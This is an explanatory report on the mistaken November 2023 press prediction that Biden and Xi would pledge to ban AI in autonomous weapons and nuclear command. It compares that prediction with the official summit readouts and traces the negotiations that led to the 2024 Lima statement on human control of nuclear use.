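# The expected Biden–Xi pledge on AI weapons and nuclear control, and what came instead (2023–2024)

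## What the South China Morning Post reported

In November 2023 the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, reported that US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping would pledge to ban artificial intelligence (AI) from autonomous weapons and from the control of nuclear warheads. The two presidents met on 15 November at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco. On AI, they agreed only that their governments would hold talks. A year later, in Lima, both governments affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this commitment did not cover autonomous weapons.

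The newspaper ran the story as an exclusive, with two reporters in San Francisco and one in Washington. In *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, Patrick, Magnier and Wang wrote that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" that would keep AI out of drones and other autonomous weapons, and out of "the control and deployment of nuclear warheads". They expected a "landmark agreement" at the Wednesday meeting. They cited two unnamed sources "familiar with the matter", a phrase that could describe an official of either government or someone who had only heard about the plans.

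According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), the story came out on 11 November, the Saturday before the summit. Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi Set to Meet Nov. 15 on Sidelines of APEC Summit* (2023) is dated Friday, although its editors added the newspaper's claim in an update. The dates are compatible because early Saturday in Hong Kong is still Friday in Washington, which is thirteen hours behind in November.

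The reporters also interviewed Oriana Skylar Mastro, a China specialist at Stanford University. According to Asia Times' account of her remarks, she thought a promise not to automate nuclear command should be among the first agreements between the two countries, but she doubted that Biden and Xi would agree even to talks on the subject.

The South China Morning Post does not seem to have published a correction. In December, Lau wrote in the same newspaper, in *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring*, that there were "no specifics" in what the presidents had agreed about military AI. Wang (2026), one of the three original reporters, looked ahead to President Donald Trump's visit to China in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*. By then it was unclear whether the two sides would discuss the subject at all.

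### What the prediction claimed

The sentence about the ban holds four claims, and a reader can check each of them against the official record:

1. Biden and Xi would both make a pledge.
2. They would make it at their meeting on 15 November.
3. The pledge would ban AI in autonomous weapons.
4. The pledge would ban AI in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

A pledge needs no signature or legislative vote. Both governments could have made one by recording the promise in their readouts, the summaries each side publishes after a meeting. "Ban" is a much stronger word, and a promise to discuss the risks of military AI or to use it carefully would not amount to one.

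The scope of such a ban would have depended on how it defined an autonomous weapon. The term usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, but governments disagree on the exact definition. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary on US-led guidelines for military AI, treats autonomy as a spectrum. Military terms describe positions on that spectrum by the human's role. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select the target and authorise the attack, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act without approval while a supervisor watches and can stop it. A fully automated system has no human in either role.

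Many existing weapons are hard to place on this scale. Crews can set the Patriot, an American air-defence system, to intercept incoming missiles automatically, as the Deccan Herald noted months before the summit. Many drones are not autonomous, because a pilot steers them by radio. The Chinese government has tended to define autonomous weapons very narrowly, counting only those that "do not have any human oversight and cannot be terminated" once launched. Breaking Defense pointed out that this allows China to support a ban that would exempt nearly every autonomous system an army might want to build. The pledge could therefore have meant almost nothing under Beijing's definition, even if it meant a great deal under Washington's.

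The two countries had jointly accepted nothing on these weapons beyond a set of guidelines from 2019. Lau recounts that China, the United States and 96 other countries agreed in Geneva that humans must remain responsible for using such weapons, that their development should comply with international humanitarian law, and that states should test them fully before deployment. The guidelines are not legally binding and do not ban any class of weapon.

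Nuclear command and control covers more than control of warheads. It includes the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and carry out the order, and AI could enter at any of these points. Software may help to detect incoming missiles, but it may also shorten the time for a decision, and a president could learn too late that the warning rested on bad data or a faulty sensor. The Deccan Herald reported that some countries see a possible deterrent in a machine that retaliates by itself after a first strike has killed a country's leaders.

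A year before the summit, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked a team of forecasters with strong track records how likely the United States and China each were to make a neural network (the kind of software behind most current AI) an essential component of their nuclear command systems by January 2028. Qualifying tasks included target selection, planning a missile's trajectory and removing noise from signals, but not wargaming. The median estimates were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

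Those figures combine two probabilities, that a country adopts the technology and that the public finds out by 2038. One forecaster put the chance of American adoption at 60% and the chance of its becoming public at 35%, which multiply to 21%. The same forecaster thought China more likely to adopt the technology, at 70%, but much less likely to be found out, at 15%, which gives about 10%. Such low odds of disclosure are a problem for any ban of the kind the newspaper described, since neither government could easily tell whether the other had kept it.

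### Why the nuclear half was plausible

The idea that only people should make nuclear decisions had been part of American policy discussions for almost three years. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and with China how AI affects crisis stability.

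The Arms Control Association has collected the commitments that followed. In June 2022 Britain promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. That August the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing themselves to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In October the Biden administration committed in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy, to keeping a human "in the loop". The 41 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm* (2021) had put the chance of such a commitment at 78%.

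In a June 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the administration would seek arms control discussions among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are all nuclear-armed and include China. He suggested that the talks might start with basic steps such as advance notice of missile tests, and that another measure could require "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons". The Deccan Herald reported that Chinese officials were at that time refusing even to discuss limits on their nuclear forces.

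Sullivan's phrase closely resembles the "control and deployment of nuclear warheads" that appeared in the newspaper five months later. The similarity is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two sources may have been describing what the American side hoped to secure rather than a text that both sides had accepted.

There were grounds for such a hope. A bilateral promise would have required nothing new of the United States, since, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out, it had already made the commitment on its own. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Breaking Defense before the summit that China had signalled interest in discussing rules for AI, and that the White House wanted to engage it on nuclear command in particular. China had also endorsed general statements. Business Insider's *Biden and Xi will sign a deal to keep AI out* (2023) noted that both countries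 had endorsed the responsible military use of AI at The Hague in February 2023 and joined an agreement on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England at the start of November.

The newspaper's wording went further than anything the United States had promised. A government can keep a human in the loop and still use AI to sift satellite images, filter radar signals or rank the options a president sees. A ban on AI in the control of warheads, read literally, would rule out much of that. Secretary of State Antony Blinken came closer to a ban a few days before the story appeared, when he said in Japan that AI "should not be in the loop or making the decisions" about nuclear use. But he presented this as a general American principle and declined to say what the presidents would discuss.

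The claim about autonomous weapons had no comparable basis. Steene and Jenks describe a standing Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Since the directive sets out a procedure for approving such weapons, it would have been strange for the president to renounce them at a summit while the Defense Department was following it.

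### The nuclear sentence that the State Department removed

An episode that autumn should have lowered expectations for the nuclear half of the expected pledge too. It concerned the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched at The Hague in February 2023 and invited other states to endorse. The declaration is a set of guidelines that adds no obligation under international law, though Patrick and colleagues called it a "new legal and diplomatic framework".

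The February version asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words that the three Western nuclear powers had used the year before. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this "a cardinal proposal" of the document, and an editorial from the US government broadcaster VOA also highlighted it.

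By November the sentence on nuclear weapons was gone. The revised text, which Steene and Jenks reproduce, has ten measures, none of which mentions nuclear weapons. They include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, explained the change at the United Nations on 13 November, two days before the presidents met. She said many governments had welcomed the sentence, but consultations had shown that AI and nuclear weapons were "an area that requires much more discussion". The department removed it "so that it did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse". By the time of the summit, 45 other countries had joined the United States in endorsing the text. The South China Morning Post described China as "notably absent" from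 the list.

American diplomats could not keep that sentence in a voluntary document aimed largely at friendly governments, so a stronger promise from China within the week looked doubtful. However, the deletion is limited evidence about Beijing's position. Lawfare noted that it was unclear which states besides China had objected, or exactly why, and a country without nuclear weapons may have had objections unrelated to AI. American policy had not softened either, and Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks repeated the human-in-the-loop commitment in early November.

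### How the story spread

Other outlets picked the story up within hours, and some reported it more firmly than the Post had. Bloomberg kept close to the original, writing that the presidents were "set to agree to a ban" and attributing this to the newspaper's two unidentified sources. Bloomberg had its own sources for the expected return of military-to-military communications and for American hopes of a deal on fentanyl, but it cited only the South China Morning Post for the AI ban. The US officials who had briefed Bloomberg listed AI only as a topic that Biden would raise.

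On 13 November Business Insider reported in a headline that the presidents "will sign a deal", although the original report had mentioned only a pledge, not a signing. Its article described a deal "limiting" the use of AI, which was weaker than the ban originally reported. Fox News took the story from Business Insider and, before the meeting had taken place, quoted a commentator who complained that the Biden administration "just ceded a strategic advantage".

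Other outlets also made the pledge sound more certain. Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* said the presidents "will announce a landmark deal". Yao (2023) was more careful in the text than in the title of *Biden, Xi Set to Ban AI Use in Drones, Nuclear Weapons*, writing on the day of the summit that the two leaders "reportedly are expected to agree". In *Stand and deliverable*, the consultancy Trivium China listed the ban among the summit's likely results, next to Financial Times and Associated Press reports on other subjects, and judged that the whole package would be "a massive breakthrough" if it came through.

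The repeated reports added no evidence, because they all relied on the same two people. Only one competing account had its own sources, and they expected a smaller result. On 14 November, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) cited people familiar with the matter who expected a formal channel for discussing AI, perhaps a working group. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, had heard much the same and wrote that he would be "shocked" if the presidents made a pledge.

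## What the Woodside summit produced, and why there was no ban

On AI, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside only that their governments would hold talks. Each government's readout gave the subject little space. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence about it, in which the leaders agree that the two governments should hold talks to deal with the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), listed "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among the kinds of dialogue the presidents had agreed to promote, next to a working group on counternarcotics.

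Neither readout contains the word "weapon". The White House referred to nuclear arms only in calling for the denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula and in listing arms control among the subjects of continuing consultations. The Chinese ministry did not mention them.

The two governments also described the talks differently. The White House presented them as a way to deal with risks. The Chinese ministry mentioned AI four times, always as a field for cooperation, and did not mention its dangers. It also reported Xi's complaint that American export controls were meant to stifle China's technological progress. Bishop had heard before the meeting that Beijing wanted to use any working group on AI to complain about those controls, so the two sides may have agreed to talk for different reasons.

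Biden added a little at his press conference that afternoon, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). AI was the last of three results he announced, after counternarcotics and military communications. He said experts from the two countries would meet "to discuss risk and safety issues associated with artificial intelligence", and called this a step towards determining "what's dangerous and what's acceptable". This wording suggests the governments had not yet settled which uses of AI to rule out. Reporters asked him about Taiwan, fentanyl and the war in Gaza, but not about the reported ban.

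All four claims in the newspaper's prediction fail against this record:

| What the newspaper predicted | What happened on 15 November 2023 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi would both make a pledge | Both agreed to government talks on AI, but neither promised to give anything up | No |
| They would make it at their meeting | The meeting went ahead without a pledge | No |
| The pledge would ban AI in autonomous weapons | Neither government mentioned autonomous weapons | No |
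| The pledge would ban AI in the control of nuclear warheads | Neither government mentioned AI in nuclear command and control | No |

The newspaper was right that the presidents would discuss AI and announce something about it. But a later or private pledge would not make the prediction correct, because Patrick and colleagues had described an agreement "set to be announced" at the meeting itself. In May 2024, six months after the summit, the South China Morning Post (2024) wrote that the two sides had "not yet come to a public agreement" on human input in autonomous weapons and nuclear warheads.

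Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the result "a modest deliverable" in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023). The governments had not explained the talks' format or scope, and it was unclear who would speak for China. The Cyberspace Administration of China had taken the lead on the country's AI regulations, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led its delegation to Bletchley Park. Some coverage nevertheless described the talks as having a military purpose. Asia Times reported that they would address the use of AI in "sensitive military functions", but neither government's readout included that phrase or an equivalent.

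### Forecasts made before the meeting

American officials were lowering expectations before the newspaper published its story. In a telephone briefing on 9 November, transcribed in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing the President's Upcoming Bilateral Engagement* (2023), one official told reporters that they were not talking about "a long list of outcomes or deliverables". A Reuters reporter asked whether fentanyl, AI and American detainees would come up, and an official replied that all three were possible. When a CNN reporter asked whether to expect a joint statement, the officials answered only the other parts of the question.

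Matt Murray, the State Department's senior official for APEC, told reporters before the summit that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI, according to Breaking Defense. Semafor quoted him as wanting to "advance discussions" with APEC members and in bilateral talks. He was responsible for the wider APEC gathering, so he may not have known everything the White House was planning for the meeting with Xi.

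Independent experts had doubts too. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal agreement. He thought China's diplomacy on military AI still aimed mainly to counter American efforts to set the standards, and that Beijing distrusted talk of "responsible" use because it considered the word political. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution thought a pledge on autonomous weapons was doubtful but one on nuclear control was more likely. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called human control of nuclear weapons "the lowest-hanging fruit" and thought the two countries' shared interests were less clear on conventional weapons.

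Murray and Zhao correctly predicted no agreement on the substance, and Bishop, who had written that a pledge would shock him, was also right. But rival powers rarely renounce a class of weapons within a week, so these forecasts are not strong evidence of inside knowledge. Semafor's forecast was more impressive because its sources named what the presidents would agree to. They expected a formal channel for talks with some official participation, and both readouts confirmed government talks. Neither readout mentioned the AI working group that Semafor and Bishop had each heard might follow. MacCarthy's doubts about a pledge on autonomous weapons proved justified. He and Wang had also thought the nuclear promise would be easier, but the summit did not test this because the presidents made neither promise.

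### Obstacles to a ban on autonomous weapons

MacCarthy told Semafor that both arsenals had included autonomous drones "for some time", and he doubted that either country would back off just because AI powered some of them. Asia Times cites a 2020 study by Ryan Fedasiuk of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, who found that Chinese military experts expected AI to lower the cost of deploying forces and to improve the detection and targeting of enemies. They worried that it could upset strategic stability, but they also tended to overestimate American military AI, which strengthened the case for spending more on their own.

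A country that believes it is behind might welcome a ban on its rival's weapons, but it would want to know that the rival was complying. That would be very hard to verify for AI weapons, because two drones can look identical from the outside and differ only in whether a pilot or a program chooses the target.

A joint ban would also have needed a joint definition of autonomous weapons, and China's was unusually narrow. It does not cover a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it identifies, as long as an operator is watching and can end the attack. Most people would call that drone an autonomous weapon. A ban with a broader definition would have obliged China to give up weapons that its own definition does not cover.

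The two governments voted differently at the United Nations that autumn on a General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons. The resolution, proposed by Austria, only asked the Secretary-General to collect views, write a report and put the subject on the agenda. Breaking Defense reported that 164 states, including the United States, voted for it and five voted against. China was one of eight that abstained. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, said that China disagreed with parts of the text on "characteristics and definitions".

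Although Washington voted for the resolution, the Biden administration was promoting voluntary guidelines through its Political Declaration, not a ban. Breaking Defense described this as an attempt to fend off calls for a binding ban on "killer robots" while leaving room for military uses that the United States considered responsible. The United States and China also preferred to keep the subject in Geneva, where a UN group of government experts had been deadlocked for a decade. The group works by consensus, so either country could veto any treaty it disliked. "Binding law is not in the cards," wrote James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, although he thought that the United States and its allies could make progress on norms. Connolly objected that guidelines and political declarations were not enough, and said that most states agreed with her. She may well be right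 that these weapons require more, but her complaint confirms that American policy was far from the pledge the newspaper expected.

Congress was a smaller obstacle than some accounts implied. Breaking Defense wrote that US law "arguably" prevents a president from accepting a binding restriction of this kind without Congress, and Asia Times repeated the point without the "arguably". Either way, the objection applies only to binding commitments. Biden could have made a political promise in a readout without Congress, as he did on nuclear weapons a year later. The need for Congress therefore doesn't explain why there was no pledge, though it helps explain why there was no legal ban.

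### Why the nuclear promise did not come either

Most of these difficulties did not apply to nuclear command. Neither government was known to have let a machine make a launch decision, and the two could promise that people would decide on nuclear use without agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

Lawfare judged the American hopes "too ambitious", partly because Washington and Beijing did not appear to have had many direct conversations about military AI, which made even a non-binding statement difficult. Sheehan told Semafor he had heard that the United States had approached China several times about such talks and had "gotten burned", because American diplomats felt that the Chinese were not seriously engaging.

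China also had reasons to hesitate over a seemingly harmless sentence. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that Beijing is inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Negotiating on the subject with Washington would have put some visible distance between China and Russia. The United States had little to offer in return, since it had already made the same promise on its own.

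### Two explanations for the mistaken report

The newspaper's two sources may have been wrong about what the governments planned. A reporter asked Jake Sullivan about the story two days before the summit, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023). Sullivan said AI would be part of the discussion, but "I cannot confirm that report", and he was "not exactly sure where it came from". If a landmark agreement on AI had been close, the president's national security adviser would almost certainly have known about it.

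Sullivan's answer is weaker evidence against the report than it looks. He did not deny the report, and he had opened the briefing by saying he would not get "too far ahead of the meeting", so he might have answered in much the same way if the report had been accurate. The reporter had also asked only about autonomous weapons, not nuclear control. However, Sullivan expressed no hope for progress on AI, though he did for fentanyl and military communications, and the presidents announced results on both of those.

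Alternatively, the sources may have described language that the two governments were discussing but did not settle in time. The best evidence for this is a New York Times report that Lawfare quotes. It called a bar on AI in nuclear command and control one of the "critical issues" of the summit and said the two sides had set up no formal discussions about it. Instead, according to Biden's aides, Sullivan would "keep talking" about it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official, which implies that the two men had already raised the subject. Asialink adds that the nuclear sentence the governments finally agreed on in Lima in November 2024 took more than a year to negotiate, so those negotiations must have begun by the time of the Woodside summit.

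The newspaper may have known that the two governments were still negotiating. Best of AI's *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in drones*, a machine-written summary of the original article, mentions a US-China joint statement that was still incomplete because of disagreements over Ukraine, Israel, Taiwan and the South China Sea. Machine-written summaries are poor sources, but if this one is accurate, the absence of AI from its list of disagreements might suggest that the governments had agreed on AI and lost the pledge when the joint statement fell through.

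The readouts make that unlikely. The two governments issued no joint statement, but their separate texts match almost word for word on climate change and passenger flights, and both record the return of the same military talks. Agreed language could therefore appear in both texts without a joint statement. A finished pledge on AI would probably have appeared in both too, which suggests that if negotiators were discussing one, they had not finished it.

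The two explanations are compatible, since each fits a different half of the prediction. The sources had plausibly heard of a real American proposal on nuclear control and took it for a settled agreement. The prediction about weapons has much less support. Neither government's policy pointed towards a ban, and the New York Times passage concerns only nuclear command, so it seems more likely that the sources were mistaken about weapons or stretched a general conversation about military AI into a promise.

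The public record does not establish why the Woodside summit produced no ban. In Lima a year later, Sullivan told reporters that "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), but he did not explain how the Chinese position had changed. His remark would be true whether the Chinese had rejected a draft in November 2023 or had never seen one.

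## How the two governments reached the Lima statement

The AI talks that Biden and Xi had agreed on at Woodside did not begin until May 2024, and nuclear talks were going badly in the meantime. In November 2023 American officials had proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to avoid clashes in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that China had given no substantive response and had declined a follow-up meeting. None of these proposals concerned AI. If the governments were already negotiating over human control of nuclear weapons, they were probably doing so elsewhere, most likely in the private meetings between Sullivan and Wang Yi.

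### Dean's appeal and the talks in Geneva

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, invited China and Russia to match a commitment already made by the United States, Britain and France never to leave a decision on nuclear use to AI. The Japan Times reported that he "urged" them to do so, which makes the invitation sound more planned than it was. According to the transcript, the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean did not raise the subject in his opening remarks. A reporter from Breaking Defense asked whether the United States would discuss with China human control over responses to cyberattacks. Dean was not sure whether the reporter had nuclear weapons in mind, but said the question reminded him of the American commitment. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he added,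 especially among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

Earlier in the same briefing, a reporter from Kyodo News had asked Dean directly whether he saw any chance of controlling AI in nuclear command through the talks with China. Dean mostly praised the Political Declaration, which 54 states besides the United States had endorsed by then, and said that progress on nuclear stability required "a willing partner". He gave no sign of knowing about any private negotiation on the subject.

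Secretary of State Blinken and Wang Yi had agreed in Beijing in April to hold the AI talks in Geneva. Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that an American official, asked by journalists whether the nuclear question would be a priority, said only that the two sides would discuss "the full range of risks". Capelouto (2024) cited a Breaking Defense report in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* that AI's role in nuclear arsenals was probably not on the agenda. American officials also ruled out a joint statement.

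The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to the Chinese readout, as translated by the website Geopolitechs. He brought officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

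Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry for the Geneva meeting, so it was not an obvious place to settle a question about nuclear command. But Sullivan's staff attended, as did staff from the Party's foreign affairs office, which Wang Yi directed. The meeting could therefore have helped Sullivan and Wang's own discussions without producing anything itself.

The public summaries do not show whether it did. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) recorded an exchange of views on safety and American concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese account, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and repression"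 in the field. Neither account mentioned nuclear weapons. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, saw signs of tension in the two summaries, and Sullivan later conceded that the session had no significant results. In the article that Asialink republished, he said the two sides had identified critical areas of risk for further work, but he did not name them.

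### Chhabra's remarks in June

Six weeks after Geneva, Chhabra spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Ellen Nakashima of The Washington Post asked him whether AI in nuclear command had come up in the talks. According to the event transcript, *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), he restated the American position that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and said allies widely agreed. When Nakashima asked whether that included China, he replied that it was "not agreed by China to date".

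The Washington Times (2024) reported the same day that Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the Geneva talks. Chhabra did not say this in the exchange with Nakashima, and he later declined to describe private diplomatic discussions. The newspaper may have learned it from someone else, but it named no other source. Chhabra's words fit a refusal and an unfinished negotiation equally well, and Sullivan's later accounts imply that a negotiation was under way at the time.

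Chhabra also said that day that the Chinese sometimes told American officials that the West was in a position to worry about safety while they concentrated on deploying the technology. He added that participants in unofficial talks between the two countries agreed little on the leading risks. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was more hopeful in his remarks the same day. He thought China was unwilling to discuss anything that might limit the growth of its nuclear arsenal but might talk about other nuclear issues, including AI. He said both countries understood "on some level" the challenges AI posed to nuclear command and control.

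Sullivan and Wang Yi kept their channel open over the summer and met outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) described the meeting as part of an effort to maintain communication. According to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the Chinese press release also indicated that the two governments planned a second round of AI talks.

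### The Seoul blueprint

Less than two weeks later, at a summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September, China declined to endorse a text that contained a nuclear commitment. The summit was the second in a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which had begun at The Hague in 2023. The text was a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" of twenty paragraphs. The fifth, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The wording is almost identical to what the three Western nuclear powers had submitted to the non-proliferation conference in 2022.

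Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that the United States was among the roughly 60 countries that endorsed the blueprint, and that China had endorsed the more modest "call to action" at The Hague the year before. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

China may have declined to sign the blueprint because of the nuclear clause, as the title of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggests. But that clause is only part of one paragraph. The blueprint also singles out AI-enabled weapons for policy attention and acknowledges, among other initiatives, the American-led Political Declaration, which China had not joined. China could have objected to any of this, or to joining a group that excluded Russia.

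Beijing did not explain its decision. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), a Chinese television reporter asked Mao about China's part in the summit. She said its delegation had argued for "a prudent and responsible attitude" to AI, among other principles, but did not mention the blueprint. The state-run Global Times complained that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" China's decision not to back the document. It also reported that Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the ministry's arms control department, had led the delegation. So Chinese arms control officials had considered a Western-worded pledge of human control just over two months before Xi accepted a shorter one.

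### What the two governments published after Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside the APEC summit. Sullivan told reporters afterwards, according to the White House transcript, that it was the first time the United States and China had made such a statement. He was concerned about the longer-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields, and he considered human control "a good place to start". He did not think either country was about to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons.

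A reporter noted that China had rejected the Seoul text and asked Sullivan how its position had changed. Sullivan replied that he could not speak for Beijing's decision-making. When a reporter then asked whether the Chinese had changed their position during the negotiation, he said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and left the reporters to draw their own conclusions.

The presidents did not sign a document or issue a joint statement. The White House published its own readout, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published two accounts. The first was *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours later, according to the time stamps on its website, the ministry published a longer commentary by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

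| Subject | White House readout | Main Chinese Foreign Ministry readout | Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need | Presidents "stressed" the need | Presidents "affirmed" the need |
| Addressing the risks of AI and making it safer | Included | Absent | Included |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Included | Absent | Included |
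| Autonomous weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The nuclear sentence is identical after the verb in all three English texts: "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Washington and Beijing are unlikely to have arrived at this wording separately, so they must have agreed on it in advance. The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" probably means little, since the Chinese ministry used both verbs on the same day.

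The sentence does not mention AI, but each government placed it in a passage about AI, and both treated it elsewhere as a statement about AI. Sullivan told reporters it concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the presidents as calling for human control "instead of AI", words that appear in neither government's readout.

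The main Chinese readout omits two passages on the dangers of AI that the White House included. Apart from the nuclear sentence, the rest of its text on AI is about international cooperation and "AI for good". The ministry had made a similar choice after Woodside, when it described AI only as a field for cooperation. But the spokesperson's overview includes both passages, so China did not dispute that the presidents had agreed on them. Readers who compared only the two main readouts could easily mistake the sentence on military AI for an American addition.

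That sentence may have come from the Chinese side. In the overview, the presidents stress the need to "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" when developing AI for the military, the phrase Mao had used about Seoul. The White House version uses "in a prudent and responsible manner". These words are common in diplomacy, so the resemblance is weak evidence, but they are closer to China's language that autumn than to the detailed measures in the Political Declaration.

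American officials and outside experts have described the result differently. Sullivan told reporters that the White House readout would state the nuclear point "as an agreement", and he later called it a "joint statement" in an article. In the readout itself, the leaders affirm a need. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a "mutual declaration" that fell short of a formal agreement, in which neither country made its policy conditional on the other's acceptance. On this view, the governments negotiated when and in what setting to announce a position each already held. This describes the commitment more accurately than Sullivan did, although the identical wording suggests that the governments negotiated the text too.

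### How long the negotiation took

Sullivan, the main source on the negotiation, has given two different figures for its length. In the article republished by Asialink, he wrote that the sentence took "more than a year of negotiation". In *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, a PBS interview broadcast in February 2026, he said it took "nearly a year".

This small difference matters for the South China Morning Post's prediction because the Lima meeting took place a year and a day after the Woodside summit. The longer figure would mean the negotiation began before the summit, early enough for the newspaper's sources to have heard of it. If the negotiation lasted nearly a year, it began after the summit, and the sources could have known only what the American side hoped to propose.

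The written figure is probably more reliable, since Sullivan would have had time to check it. He was imprecise about dates in the interview, where he also placed the May talks in Geneva in "the summer of 2024". The New York Times reported at the time of the Woodside summit that he would "keep talking" to Wang Yi about AI in nuclear command, which also suggests an earlier start. His June 2023 speech is less helpful, because the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* described the speech's aim as a global accord, which does not show that he had proposed a text to China.

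Both figures could also be honest approximations. Negotiations of this kind often begin with one official mentioning an idea to another, so Sullivan may have counted once from the first conversation and once from the first draft. The public record does not show whether the two governments had begun to negotiate a sentence before Woodside.

### Why Beijing agreed

In his article, Sullivan attributed the slow negotiation to Beijing's scepticism of American proposals and Russia's opposition to similar language. "With the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit," he wrote. Both reasons are plausible, and China's silence on the November 2023 proposals supports the first, but neither explains why China eventually agreed. Its distrust of Washington had not obviously lessened by November 2024, and a bilateral statement with the United States was at least as awkward for its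 relations with Russia as the Seoul blueprint would have been.

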